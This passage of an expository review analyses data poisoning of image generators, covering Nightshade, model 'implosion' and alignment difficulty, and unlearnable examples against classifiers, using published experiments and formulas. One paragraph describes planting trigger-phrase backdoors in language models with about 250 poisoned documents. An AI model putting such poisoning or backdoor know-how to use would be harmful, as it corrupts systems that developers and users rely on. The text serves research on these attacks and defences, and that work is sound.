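Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found a strong effect of this kind in unpoisoned data. They compared the proportion of women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the proportion in its training pictures. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance in its data by 12.57 percentage points on average. But many training captions named the person's gender or described the setting, while the test prompts did neither. The exaggeration fell to 4.35 points when the researchers kept only captions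 that resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender, and to 0.68 points when they used the training captions as prompts.

So a large generator can reproduce the proportions in its data very closely, provided the prompt matches the captions. This also fits the results of Pan and colleagues, who used "A photo of a" followed by the category for every caption and prompt.

The mismatch can't account for all of Nightshade's results, however. For 500 mislabelled pictures to produce 77% failures, about 150 of the 2,260 clean captions would have to be relevant. For 1,000 to produce 92%, about 90 would have to be. For Nightshade's 45 or so pictures, 2% of the clean total, to produce 90%, only five would have to be. The clean data was the same in each case, so the mismatch may raise all three rates, but something else has to explain why Nightshade needs so many fewer pictures.

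Nightshade's makers would point to agreement. The one-dimensional example used earlier, with clean dogs at −1 and catlike ones at +1, shows how much agreement can do. Let $m$ be the network's answer for "dog" under heavy noise, and $a$ the poisoned share. The average loss and its slope are

$$L(m) = (1-a)(m+1)^2 + a(m-1)^2, \qquad \frac{dL}{dm} = 2\,(m + 1 - 2a)$$

A model that already draws dogs well starts at $m=-1$. Its error on clean dogs is zero there, so at first only the poisoned pictures move the answer. That is why a few of them can have a visible effect so quickly. As soon as the answer moves, the clean pictures begin to pull it back. The two balance at $m = 2a-1$, which for $a$ = 18% is −0.64, still much nearer to a dog. In this example, agreement makes the model learn the poison faster but doesn't change the final value of $m$.

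Wu and colleagues offer a related explanation for why their perturbed pictures worked better than ordinary mislabelled ones. A pretrained model makes larger errors on the perturbed pictures, so each one changes the weights more. They confirmed that the loss was higher but did not show that this caused the extra damage. The perturbed pictures' advantage was ten points for Stable Diffusion 2.1, one point for SDXL, and slightly negative for FLUX. An experiment by Pan and colleagues also suggests that the effect of uniformity is limited. Poisoning pictures that appeared more than once in the training set, instead of a random selection, raised the rate of wrong objects by 0.5 to 4 points.

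Guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt, should reduce failures from dirty-label poison, although in principle it could turn a small share into a large one. With 2,260 ordinary cats in the training set, even mild guidance ($w=1$) should reduce the predicted failures from 18% to about 4%, which makes the observed 77% even harder to explain.

For Nightshade, the calculation can give a different result if the network can tell a perturbed dog from an ordinary cat. Stable Diffusion's usual guidance setting of 7.5 corresponds to $w=6.5$ in the formula given earlier. At that strength, a poisoned share of 2% becomes 90% of results if "dog" is only about 2.6 times as likely a caption for a poisoned picture as for a clean picture of a dog. That is possible, since many clean pictures have captions that don't use the word "dog", such as "husky in the snow". Repeating Pan and colleagues'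 test of different guidance weights on a model poisoned with Nightshade would show how much of the attack's strength comes from guidance.

The last possibility is that training stopped too early for the model to match the proportions in its data. In the one-dimensional example, stopping early leaves the model with less poison than the formula predicts, because its answer starts at the clean value and moves toward the final one. A model trained from scratch doesn't start with the clean answer. Because networks tend to learn shared patterns first, it may learn a tight cluster of typical cats sooner than 2,260 varied pictures of dogs. Partway through training, it might draw the poison's cats well and real dogs badly.

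If so, more training on the same mixed data should bring the failure rate down towards 18%, which would be a kind of self-correction. The evidence for this is thin. Pan and colleagues found that longer training did not strengthen the poison, but their models were already close to the predicted rate. Wu and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 5,000 steps with 256 pictures per step, or about 100 passes through the data. The poison still worked at the end, but the formula predicts a high failure rate anyway with so few clean pictures per concept.

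In Shan and colleagues' attacks, all the poisoned pictures of a concept steered the model toward the same wrong concept. Pan and colleagues drew their mislabelled pictures at random from nine or fourteen other categories, so the pictures shared a stamp but paired the same caption with different things. The share of wrong results stayed near the poisoned share in Pan's experiments and went far above it in Shan's, as one would expect if Zhao's side of the argument were right. But the datasets, captions and starting models differed too. An experiment that changed only the number of wrong concepts would be better evidence than the comparison between the two papers.

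### A fixed share or a fixed number

The number of poisoned images Nightshade needs grows with the amount of clean data, but research on language models has found a different pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that such models process. They added documents designed to create a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough, whatever the size of the model or the dataset. Researchers had previously generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data.

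If the same were true of image generators, larger scrapes would offer no protection, and Zhao's claim that they do more damage would be easier to defend. The two findings are compatible, though, because only one of the attacks has to compete with clean examples. A trigger phrase that occurs only in the poisoned documents has none, so the model learns about it entirely from those documents, even if billions of ordinary ones are added. "Dog" has clean examples in every scrape, and their number grows with the dataset.

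In image recognition, too, an attack with a narrow target needs few poisoned images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack on a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures. With 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the data, the attackers made the model mislabel one image of their choice 60% of the time. The model only had to be wrong about that image, and almost nothing else in the dataset was relevant to it.

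Most of what artists might want to protect is less common in training data than "dog" but more common than a secret trigger. A character that an illustrator invented last month may appear in only a few dozen pictures on the web, nearly all of them posted by the illustrator. If those pictures carry Nightshade's perturbation, there are few clean ones to counteract them, however large the scrape. Common animals have hundreds of thousands of clean pictures. LAION-Aesthetic contains 600,000 pictures of dogs, so poisoning "dog" at Nightshade's rate of 2% would take about 12,000 images.

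## When many concepts are poisoned at once

In experiments by Zhao's team, generators with enough poisoned concepts began to fail on every prompt, including prompts about things that nobody had attacked, which the team calls *implosion*. The mixture formula doesn't predict this, because it treats each caption separately. If artists poison "dog" and "hat", an ideal generator draws some wrong pictures for those two words and still draws seashells well. The argument that poison cancels out also suggests that the rest of the model should be safe, because when unrelated artists tie hundreds of words to random destinations, their errors have no common direction.

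In these experiments, all the poisoned pictures of a given word pointed to one destination, but the destinations of different words were not coordinated. The experiments therefore test whether attacks on different words cancel each other out, but not whether ten rival attacks on "dog" would.

### From two concepts to a thousand

Shan and colleagues began with two attacks on one model. They used a hundred Nightshade images to link "dog" to cats and another hundred to link "fantasy art" to impressionism. When a prompt contained both terms, the model combined the two errors and drew a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

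They then chose nouns at random from the training captions and attacked each one with 100 Nightshade pictures. To judge the model as a whole, they had it generate pictures from 20,000 captions in MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and calculated two scores. The alignment score uses CLIP to rate how well each picture matches its prompt. The other score, FID, compares the generated pictures with real COCO photographs without using the prompts.

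| Poisoned concepts | SDXL, updated: alignment | SDXL, updated: FID | Trained from scratch: alignment | Trained from scratch: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | not reported | not reported | 0.22 | 44.2 |

AttnGAN, a generator from 2017, has an alignment score of 0.26 and an FID of 35.5, while random noise has 0.20 and 49.4. With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL was worse than AttnGAN on both measures. Its pictures of "a person", "a painting" and "seashell", none of which the team had attacked, were also visibly worse. With 500 or more poisoned concepts, those pictures looked like random noise.

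Poisoned pictures made up a large share of the SDXL update. For 250 concepts, the team added 25,000 poisoned pictures to either 100,000 or 50,000 clean ones (the paper gives both figures), which is 20% or 33% of the total. The model trained from scratch had a million clean pictures, so its poisoned share was only 2.4% with 250 concepts and 4.8% with 500. Even so, its FID had doubled by the time 500 concepts were poisoned.

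That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few percent of bad data is harmless. Chen and colleagues used the same collection of web pictures and also measured FID against COCO, yet their models improved when 5% of the captions were swapped at random. Random swaps give each word unrelated errors, whereas Nightshade gives each attacked word 100 pictures with the same error. The training details and the kind of poison also differed, so they could help explain the different results.

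Shan and colleagues suggested that a generator first forms coarse features, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and then refines them into a dog. Each attack might slightly damage coarse features that many concepts share. They left a full explanation to later work, and Ding and colleagues took up the question.

### Alignment Difficulty

Ding and colleagues describe learning to follow captions as matching two graphs. One graph links captions with similar meanings, and the other links pictures that look alike. Each training pair gives the model one match between a caption and a picture, and the model has to work out the remaining matches from these examples.

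Clean pairs make this fairly easy, because the graphs have similar shapes. "Dog" is close to "puppy" in one, and pictures of dogs are close to pictures of puppies in the other. A poisoned pair ties "dog" to a point among the cats. Ding and colleagues measure how much trouble a whole dataset causes with a quantity that they call *Alignment Difficulty*, or AD:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

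Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the picture and caption of pair $i$, $N$ is the number of pairs, and each $D$ is a distance between 0 and 1. In the main experiments the distances came from CLIP, and the weight $\alpha$ was 0.8.

The left-hand term, the *feature* part, is the average mismatch between a picture and its own caption. A picture of a cat captioned "dog" raises it. The right-hand term, the *structure* part, compares picture-caption pairs with one another. It rises when two pictures look alike but have unrelated captions, or look different but have related captions. The miscaptioned cat raises this part too, because it resembles cats captioned "cat" and shares a caption with dogs it doesn't resemble.

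Ding and colleagues prove that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts. Their proof uses a simplified dataset in which every concept has $n$ pairs and the attacker replaces $m$ of them in each of $C_P$ concepts, with a different destination for each concept. Every distance is 0 if two items belong to the same concept and 1 if they don't. The clean dataset then has an AD of zero, and the poisoned one has at least

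$$\text{AD} \;\ge\; \alpha\,\frac{m\,C_P}{N} \;+\; 4(1-\alpha)\,\frac{m(n-m)\,C_P}{N^2}$$

Both terms grow with $C_P$, but so does the poisoned share of the dataset, $m\,C_P/N$, because the attacker adds another $m$ poisoned pictures with each new concept. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs where 500 concepts each have 40 of their 50 pairs poisoned, the left-hand term is 0.32 and the right-hand term is about 0.00006. So the theorem shows little more than that a dataset with more poison is harder to learn. It doesn't establish that many small attacks do more harm than a few large ones.

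If AD does predict implosion, artists can cause it without agreeing on what each poisoned word should produce. A mismatch adds to the feature part of the formula whether "dog" leads to a cat or a lamp, so splitting the poison for one word among ten target concepts wouldn't reduce that part. In the simplified dataset, the split would slightly raise the structure part, because the poisoned pictures would no longer resemble one another.

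### The conjecture about averages

The link from AD to implosion is a conjecture. Ding and colleagues propose that beyond some level of difficulty, the network can no longer learn all the associations in its data. They suggest it instead learns a weighted average of the pictures connected with each caption, which may not look like anything. They can't say what that level is, since it depends on the model and the data.

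An ideal generator would not have to compromise between clean and poisoned pairs, because it can learn to produce both dogs and cats for one caption. The graph model has to compromise when the pairs conflict, because it assumes that each caption matches exactly one picture. The conjecture holds only if real networks run out of capacity, which Ding and colleagues don't measure directly.

The indirect evidence comes from cross-attention maps. In a model where only "bird" was poisoned to produce chandeliers, the map for "bird" outlined a chandelier. In imploded models, most maps looked like scattered noise. Prompts with two objects, such as a book under a clock, produced nearly the same map for both, as if the model could no longer distinguish the two words.

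A theoretical result by Chen and colleagues shows how bad captions could blur concepts together. In their simplified model, each class is a cluster with mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Adding random noise of variance $\gamma^2$ to the numbers that represent the captions makes the generator learn a cluster with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\hat\mu}{1+\gamma^2}, \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma + \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\lVert\hat\mu\rVert^2\, I$$

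where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the extra spread is equal in all directions. At $\gamma = 0.1$ the mean moves by only 1%. At $\gamma = 1$ every class has moved halfway to a common centre and spread out widely. The classes then begin to overlap, much as the conjecture predicts. But this noise is random, and the model has no poisoned pictures that agree with one another.

### How the generators fared

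To test their theory, Ding and colleagues updated three Stable Diffusion models on 50,000 image-text pairs each. They picked concepts from the 500 most common nouns for objects in LAION-Aesthetic, assigned each a random destination concept, and used 40 poisoned images per concept. Poisoned images therefore made up 8% of the update with 100 concepts, 20% with 250, and 40% with 500.

The poisoned share of a single concept changed much less. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of the clean captions, an update with 100 poisoned concepts contains about 46 clean "dog" images and 40 poisoned ones. With 500 poisoned concepts, it contains 30 clean "dog" images and still 40 poisoned ones. The poisoned share rises only from 47% to 57%, so most of any further damage must come from the attacks on other words.

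They tested the models on 1,000 nouns, half of them from a list they never poisoned. A picture counted as accurate if its CLIP score against the prompt was above 0.236, a threshold that 90% of pictures from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 pass. A second CLIP-based score rated whether a picture was attractive. The table shows the percentage of accurate pictures, with the percentage that passed both tests in brackets.

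| Generator and poison | No poison | 100 concepts | 250 concepts | 500 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, mislabelled pictures | 90 (88) | 65 (58) | 43 (42) | 36 (36) |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Nightshade pictures | 90 (88) | 73 (66) | 62 (55) | 57 (47) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, mislabelled pictures | 91 (89) | 85 (18) | 81 (17) | 72 (12) |
| SDXL, mislabelled pictures | 88 (88) | 56 (50) | 52 (46) | 47 (38) |
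| Trained from scratch, mislabelled pictures | 76 (73) | 64 (52) | 54 (47) | 52 (48) |

The poisoning damaged attacked and unattacked nouns about equally. With 100 mislabelled concepts, 64% of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures of attacked nouns were accurate, compared with 66% for the other nouns. With 500, accuracy fell to 37% for attacked nouns and 34% for the others. The spread of poisoning to synonyms can't explain most of the damage to unattacked nouns, because 78% of them had no synonym among the candidates for poisoning.

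Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed oddly, with many of its pictures coming out as a single block of colour. Most of its output still passed the accuracy test, which casts some doubt on that test. Ding and colleagues suspect that the model's decoder, which its developers tuned on high-quality pictures, can't properly decode the unusual latents from an imploding model.

For the model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs, the paper gives 40 poisoned pictures per concept, but its formula gives 120. The AD values were almost identical to those of the smaller updates, which is consistent with 120, since that would make the poisoned shares the same 8, 20 and 40%. This model hardly got worse between 250 and 500 concepts, even though the number of poisoned pictures doubled.

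AD only partly tracked the damage. For mislabelled pictures, the feature part rose from 0.514 to 0.703, in almost exact proportion to the poisoned share, as the proof implies. The structure part fell slightly, from 0.149 to 0.144, although the theorem predicts a rise. Ding and colleagues think the random destinations changed the structure in directions that partly cancelled out, but the model was still damaged.

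AD also fails to rank different kinds of poison by the damage they do. Nightshade attacks on 500 concepts had a slightly lower AD than mislabelled pictures of 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470) but did more damage, with accuracy at 57% under Nightshade and 65% under mislabelling. This is probably because AD relies on CLIP, and Nightshade's perturbations affect CLIP much less than they affect a generator's encoder.

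### More concepts or more poison

In all of these tests, the number of concepts and the amount of poison rose together. Other experiments help separate their effects. Ding and colleagues also updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on data in which a single poisoned concept made up 1%, and repeated this for five different concepts. Accuracy on the poisoned concept fell to 12%, while accuracy on unpoisoned concepts stayed at 83%. The pictures of the poisoned concept were still attractive, so the model had learned a wrong association without imploding.

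They ran two further tests on datasets with fixed lists of classes. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 pictures each, and they added 3,000 mislabelled pictures to every poisoned class. They trained the CIFAR-10 generators from scratch. For ImageNet, they trained a clean generator, then updated it on 5,000 pictures from 100 of the 1,000 classes. Each poisoned class in the update had 50 mislabelled pictures and no clean ones. They used a separate classifier to judge the results.

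| Dataset | Poisoned classes | Poisoned share of training data or update | Accuracy on unpoisoned classes | Accuracy on poisoned classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0% | 96% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11% | 62% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 19% | 68% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 32% | 87% | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 38% | none | 43% |
| ImageNet | 0 | 0% | 74% | none |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10% | 72% | 1% |
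| ImageNet | 50 | 50% | 57% | under 1% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 100% | 19% | 0% |

The CIFAR-10 generators didn't implode. Their unpoisoned classes suffered, but the damage didn't grow as the poisoning increased, and those classes did best when eight of the ten were poisoned. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the small vocabulary. An ordinary network can learn ten one-word captions, including the wrong associations. That fits the idea that implosion happens when a network runs out of capacity. A web scrape is very different because it contains thousands of nouns.

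On ImageNet, overall accuracy fell to 17.1% once all 100 classes in the update were poisoned. Accuracy also fell on the 900 classes outside the update, although the generator had not been trained on wrong pictures of them. This is an extreme case, because the update contained no correct pairs, and no real scrape would be like that.

The milder ImageNet case is more informative. Ten poisoned classes made up 10% of the update and lowered scores on the other classes by about one percentage point. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, 100 mislabelled concepts made up only 8% of the update but lowered scores on untouched concepts by 24 points. This suggests that the number of concepts itself matters, but the updates also differed tenfold in size, and the team scored them differently. A better test would spread the same 20,000 poisoned pictures over 50, 100 and 500 concepts, with everything else equal.

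The attackers' choice of words seems to matter much less. The team poisoned 500 nouns ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, then tested the model on unpoisoned nouns ranked 501 to 1,000. About 39% of the pictures passed both tests, compared with 38% after attacks on the 500 most common nouns.

### Small updates and a chosen learning rate

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had trained on more than 170 million image-caption pairs before the experiment, so it is surprising that an update with 4,000 mislabelled pictures could undo so much of that training. The effect depends on how far the update moves the model's weights, which the *learning rate* controls. Ding and colleagues set this rate to 0.00004 for the poisoned models, following the Nightshade experiments. If they used a lower rate for the clean comparison models, part of the measured damage would be due to the difference in rates rather than the poison.

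With 8% of the data mislabelled, the updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 lost 25 points of accuracy, while the model trained from scratch lost 12 or 13. This is another reason to suspect the update procedure, because the updated model's 170 million earlier examples should have helped protect it. A developer who updates more cautiously might see much less damage.

Nightshade's results from training from scratch avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence that implosion is real. In those results, FID doubled when 4.8% of the training images were poisoned. If the share is what matters at larger scale, the same effect could take about 29 million poisoned images in LAION-Aesthetic.

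Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory. Four of the five people who wrote the implosion paper also worked on Nightshade. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, takes implosion as a starting point and reports that picture quality also declines as many wrong associations accumulate in a shared model. The simpler claim that wrong labels can harm a generator has wider support. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that correcting for label noise during training improved the pictures even on standard benchmark datasets, which suggests that those datasets already contain some harmful errors.

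### Repairing an imploded model

More training on clean pictures partly repaired an imploded model. Ding and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Nightshade pictures of 500 concepts, then trained it further on clean pictures. Its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 66.0% after 5,000 clean pictures, 70.2% after 10,000, 71.5% after 20,000 and 73.3% after 30,000. The unpoisoned model's accuracy was 90%, so the extra training recovered half of the loss, and more than half of that gain came from the first 5,000 pictures.

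Clean pictures helped much less when a single concept was poisoned, probably because very few of them showed that concept. Implosion causes general damage, so pictures of almost any subject may help repair it. A target of 90% may be too high, because even the models with a single poisoned concept reached only 83% on untouched concepts after their update.

So training can partly correct for widespread poison if the later data is clean. But a poisoning tool that stayed popular would keep adding poison to each new scrape, and developers would have to find clean images elsewhere.

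Ding and colleagues recommend returning to the last version of the model before the poisoned update. This takes little compute, but it discards whatever the model learned from the clean pictures in that update. A developer who trained from scratch on scraped data that included poisoned images has no earlier version to return to.

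## When nearly every image must be perturbed: unlearnable examples

Nightshade can damage a generator when poisoned images make up only a few percent of its training data. Unlearnable examples, which are images perturbed to thwart classifiers, have almost no effect at that level. They work only when nearly every picture of a class is perturbed, but then they work extremely well, which makes them the clearest case of a poison that becomes more effective as it becomes more common.

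*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced the *unlearnable example*, an image perturbed so that a classifier trained on it learns the perturbation instead of the picture's content. The label stays correct and the picture looks normal, because no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Unlike Nightshade, which is designed to make a model learn something false, this method is designed to keep it from learning anything useful. A classifier trained on such pictures should do no better than guessing on ordinary photos.

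### Making the label too easy

Adversarial training searches for perturbations that raise the loss. Huang and colleagues search for perturbations that lower it, which they call *error-minimising noise*:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

The formula is the one for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum, and $\epsilon$ is the limit of 8/255 on each pixel value. To solve it, the program alternates between two tasks:

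1. It trains a network for a few steps on the pictures with their current noise.
2. It moves the pixels of each picture in the direction that lowers the network's loss on the correct label, and trims the change to the limit.

It stops when the network labels nearly all the perturbed pictures correctly. The noise can be different for every picture, or all pictures of a class can share one pattern.

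A small example shows why a lower loss prevents learning. Suppose a classifier has to tell dogs from cats, and every dog picture carries one faint pattern and every cat picture another. Let $m$ be the classifier's evidence for the correct label, added up from the content and the pattern. Under the usual loss for two classes, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, a picture pulls on the network's weights with a strength of

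$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start $m$ is 0 and the pull is 0.5. A pattern that is the same in every dog picture is easier to learn than dogs, which all look different, so the network picks it up first. Once the pattern alone contributes 5 to $m$, the pull drops to 0.0067, about 75 times weaker. The combined pull of a hundred perturbed pictures is then only 0.67, so the network learns little about ears or fur. It labels its training pictures correctly but does no better than chance on photos without a pattern.

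If 40 of the 100 pictures are left clean, the pattern doesn't help with them, so each still pulls with a strength of 0.5. Together they pull with a strength of 20, compared with 0.4 for the 60 perturbed pictures. The network learns what a dog looks like from the clean pictures, almost as if the perturbed ones were absent.

Real networks come to rely on the added patterns when every training picture has one. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets (2024)* describes a test that adds a class's pattern to a clean test picture and checks whether the network names that class. In the poisoned networks it examined, the pattern determined the answer, so a picture of a cat with the dog pattern would be labeled a dog.

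### How accuracy depends on the perturbed share

Huang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with different shares of the 50,000 training pictures perturbed. For comparison, they also trained it on the clean pictures alone. The table gives the percentage of clean test pictures that the network labelled correctly.

| Share perturbed | Clean part alone | Whole set, separate noise for each picture | Whole set, one pattern per class |
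|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 20% | 93.8 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| 40% | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| 60% | 89.8 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| 80% | 84.3 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| 100% | none | 19.9 | 16.4 |

Perturbing the first 80% of the pictures lowered accuracy by about 8 points, and perturbing the remaining 20% lowered it by around 70 more. The perturbed pictures were already close to useless for training at 80%, when 40,000 of them added less than 3 points to what the network had learned from 10,000 clean ones. Accuracy had stayed high because the network could still learn from the clean pictures.

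Whether the network learns a class depends on how much of that class is perturbed, rather than how much of the whole dataset. When the team perturbed only the pictures of birds, the network failed on birds but still recognised the other nine classes. In a face recognition test, they perturbed all the training photos of 50 people out of 10,575, less than half a percent of the people. The classifier recognised those 50 in 16% of their clean photos, compared with 86% for everyone else.

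This protection was less effective against *face verification*, which compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person, using features that a network has learned from many faces. Verification still worked fairly well on the 50 protected people because the network had learned good features from the other 10,525. Preventing this would require nearly everyone to use the tool.

Longer training didn't correct the error either. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added perturbed pictures of ships to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Early in training, the network recognised about 60% of clean ships, but it lost that ability as it came to rely on the noise.

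They also measured how strongly a network relies on the noise when different shares of its training data are perturbed, by adding the pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class to clean test pictures. The network named that wrong class about three times in four only when they had perturbed at least 80% of the training data. vidarh had predicted that a model would get better at ignoring alterations as they became more common, but this network ignored them only while they were uncommon and then came to depend on them.

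The effect weakens only a little when people use different tools. To imitate this, the team made two sets of class patterns and gave each picture a pattern from one of them at random. Accuracy rose from 16% with one set to 25% with two. Using two sets was less robust to random distortions, however. When these were applied during training, accuracy was 56% with two sets and 23% with one.

### Why the clean pictures still teach

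Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, give a mathematical explanation of why partial perturbation does so little. They generate their noise using a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values. They search for a perturbation from which this classifier can predict the label and, as a secondary aim, one that hides the evidence in the rest of the picture. This takes about 40 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 15 hours for one earlier method. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images reached 12.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. When they added randomly chosen perturbations to clean test pictures, the network predicted the perturbation's label 96% of the time.

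The same network reached 88.56% accuracy when trained on only 40% of the data, all of it clean. Adding the other 60% as perturbed pictures raised accuracy to 89.71%. In another comparison, adding 5,000 clean pictures improved accuracy more than adding 45,000 perturbed ones did.

Their theorem concerns a single training step. Let $\alpha$ be the perturbed share, $L_c$ the average loss on the clean pictures, and $g_c$ and $g_u$ the gradients for the clean and perturbed pictures. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each of the network's weights. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the program changes the weights by

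$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,g_c + \alpha\,g_u\big]$$

If the step is small, the clean loss changes by $g_c \cdot \Delta\theta$, which gives

$$\Delta L_c = -\eta\,\big[(1-\alpha)\,\lVert g_c\rVert^2 + \alpha\; g_c\cdot g_u\big]$$

The last term is the influence of the perturbed pictures on what the network learns from the clean ones. If the two gradients are at right angles, that term is zero, and the perturbed pictures affect the clean loss only by taking up part of each step. The clean loss then falls at 40% of its normal speed when $\alpha = 0.6$, at 10% when $\alpha = 0.9$, and not at all when $\alpha = 1$. Longer training can make up for a lower speed, but not for having too few clean pictures to learn from.

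The theorem assumes that the gradients are at right angles throughout training, but Liu and colleagues' measurements contradict this for the early part. They trained networks on fully perturbed data with eight kinds of noise and compared the gradients from clean pictures with those from their perturbed versions. A cosine of 1 means that two gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Before training, the cosines were between 0.62 and 0.73. After one pass through the data, five of the eight were above 0.99, and it took until the tenth pass for all eight to be between −0.1 and 0.01. So at first the network learns much the same thing from both versions of a picture, which may be why perturbed pictures are slightly better than nothing. These networks also had no clean training data, whereas the theorem is about mixtures. The theorem describes the later stage of training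 well but doesn't prove that perturbed pictures never interfere.

Liu and colleagues did find one side effect in mixed datasets, where the perturbed pictures made the network easier to fool. A network trained with half of its pictures perturbed was slightly more accurate on ordinary test pictures than one trained on a clean subset (89.7% against 87.7%). But when they attacked both networks by shifting every pixel value of the test pictures by 1/255, accuracy fell to 45% for the network trained on perturbed pictures and 60% for the one trained on the clean subset.

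### Other tests of partial protection

Two more papers repeated the comparison with newer kinds of noise. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures when 90% of the training pictures were perturbed.

| Experiment | Clean 10% alone | Clean 10% and perturbed 90% | All perturbed |
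|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, own noise | 68.8 | 74.8 | 12.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, own noise | 82.6 | 82.9 | 9.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, Huang's noise | 82.6 | 85.2 | 16.4 |
| Li and colleagues, pretrained network, own noise | 67.6 | 71.9 | 14.4 |
| Li and colleagues, pretrained network, Huang's noise | 67.6 | 77.3 | 61.8 |

The training procedures evidently differed, since training on the same 5,000 clean pictures alone gave much higher accuracy in Cai and colleagues' experiment than in the other two. At this share, adding the perturbed pictures did not lower accuracy in any of the three experiments, and the most effective noise in each was the one that raised it least. At other shares, adding pictures with Cai and colleagues' noise sometimes gave lower accuracy than training on the clean pictures alone, but by about one point at most.

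A developer who trains on a mixed dataset therefore gets a classifier about as good as one trained on only the clean pictures, without having to identify them. This is a kind of self-correction, but it depends entirely on the clean pictures, and each new user of the tool replaces some of them with perturbed ones. The correction weakens as the tool becomes more popular and disappears once everyone uses it, which is the opposite of the claim that popularity defeats a tool.

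One method seems to break this pattern. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with half the images left clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.2% accuracy. Adding the other half with Huang's noise raised accuracy to 92.5%, but adding it with their own noise lowered accuracy to 69.7%, so their perturbed images did interfere with what the network could learn from the clean ones.

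Their perturbation doesn't give the network an easy clue to the label. It moves each picture towards pictures of other classes, as measured by the features of a recognition network, so that the classes overlap. The quantity that it maximises is the *Bayes error*, the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_{c}\,p(c \mid x)\Big]$$

On CIFAR-10 their estimate of this error rose from 5.7% to 24.5%. A dog picture that is still labeled a dog but looks like a cat to the network is close to what Nightshade produces. This may be why the method works in mixed data, since the pictures contradict the clean ones instead of adding nothing.

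Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee only about an estimate of the Bayes error within one network's features, which is narrower than their title suggests. Another network may use different features. An unavoidable error of 24.5% would still allow about 75% accuracy, so it can't by itself explain why training on fully perturbed data gave only 28%. Adversarial training on their images raised accuracy to 74.5%.

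### Networks that already know what a dog looks like

Most experiments on unlearnable examples train a network from random weights, but many developers start from a pretrained one. Li and colleagues found that pretraining removes much of the protection. With Huang's noise on every CIFAR-10 training image, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch reached 16% accuracy, and one pretrained on ImageNet reached 62%. With another established kind of noise, the pretrained network reached 83%, close to the 84% it reached on clean data.

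In the worked example, the network learned the pattern first because it started with no features for recognizing dogs. A pretrained network already has features for fur and ears, so it can connect the content to the label as easily as it can connect the pattern. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more layers.

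They then designed noise to overcome this advantage. Each class still has its own pattern, but the search now looks for one that outweighs the picture's content, so that the network classifies a frog picture with the dog pattern as a dog. The search starts with the wrong class that the network most easily confuses with the right one, then moves to random classes, and ends with the least similar. The user still adds the patterns to correctly labeled pictures before publishing them. This reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14% when all pictures were perturbed, but leaving a tenth of them clean raised it to 72%, as the table shows.

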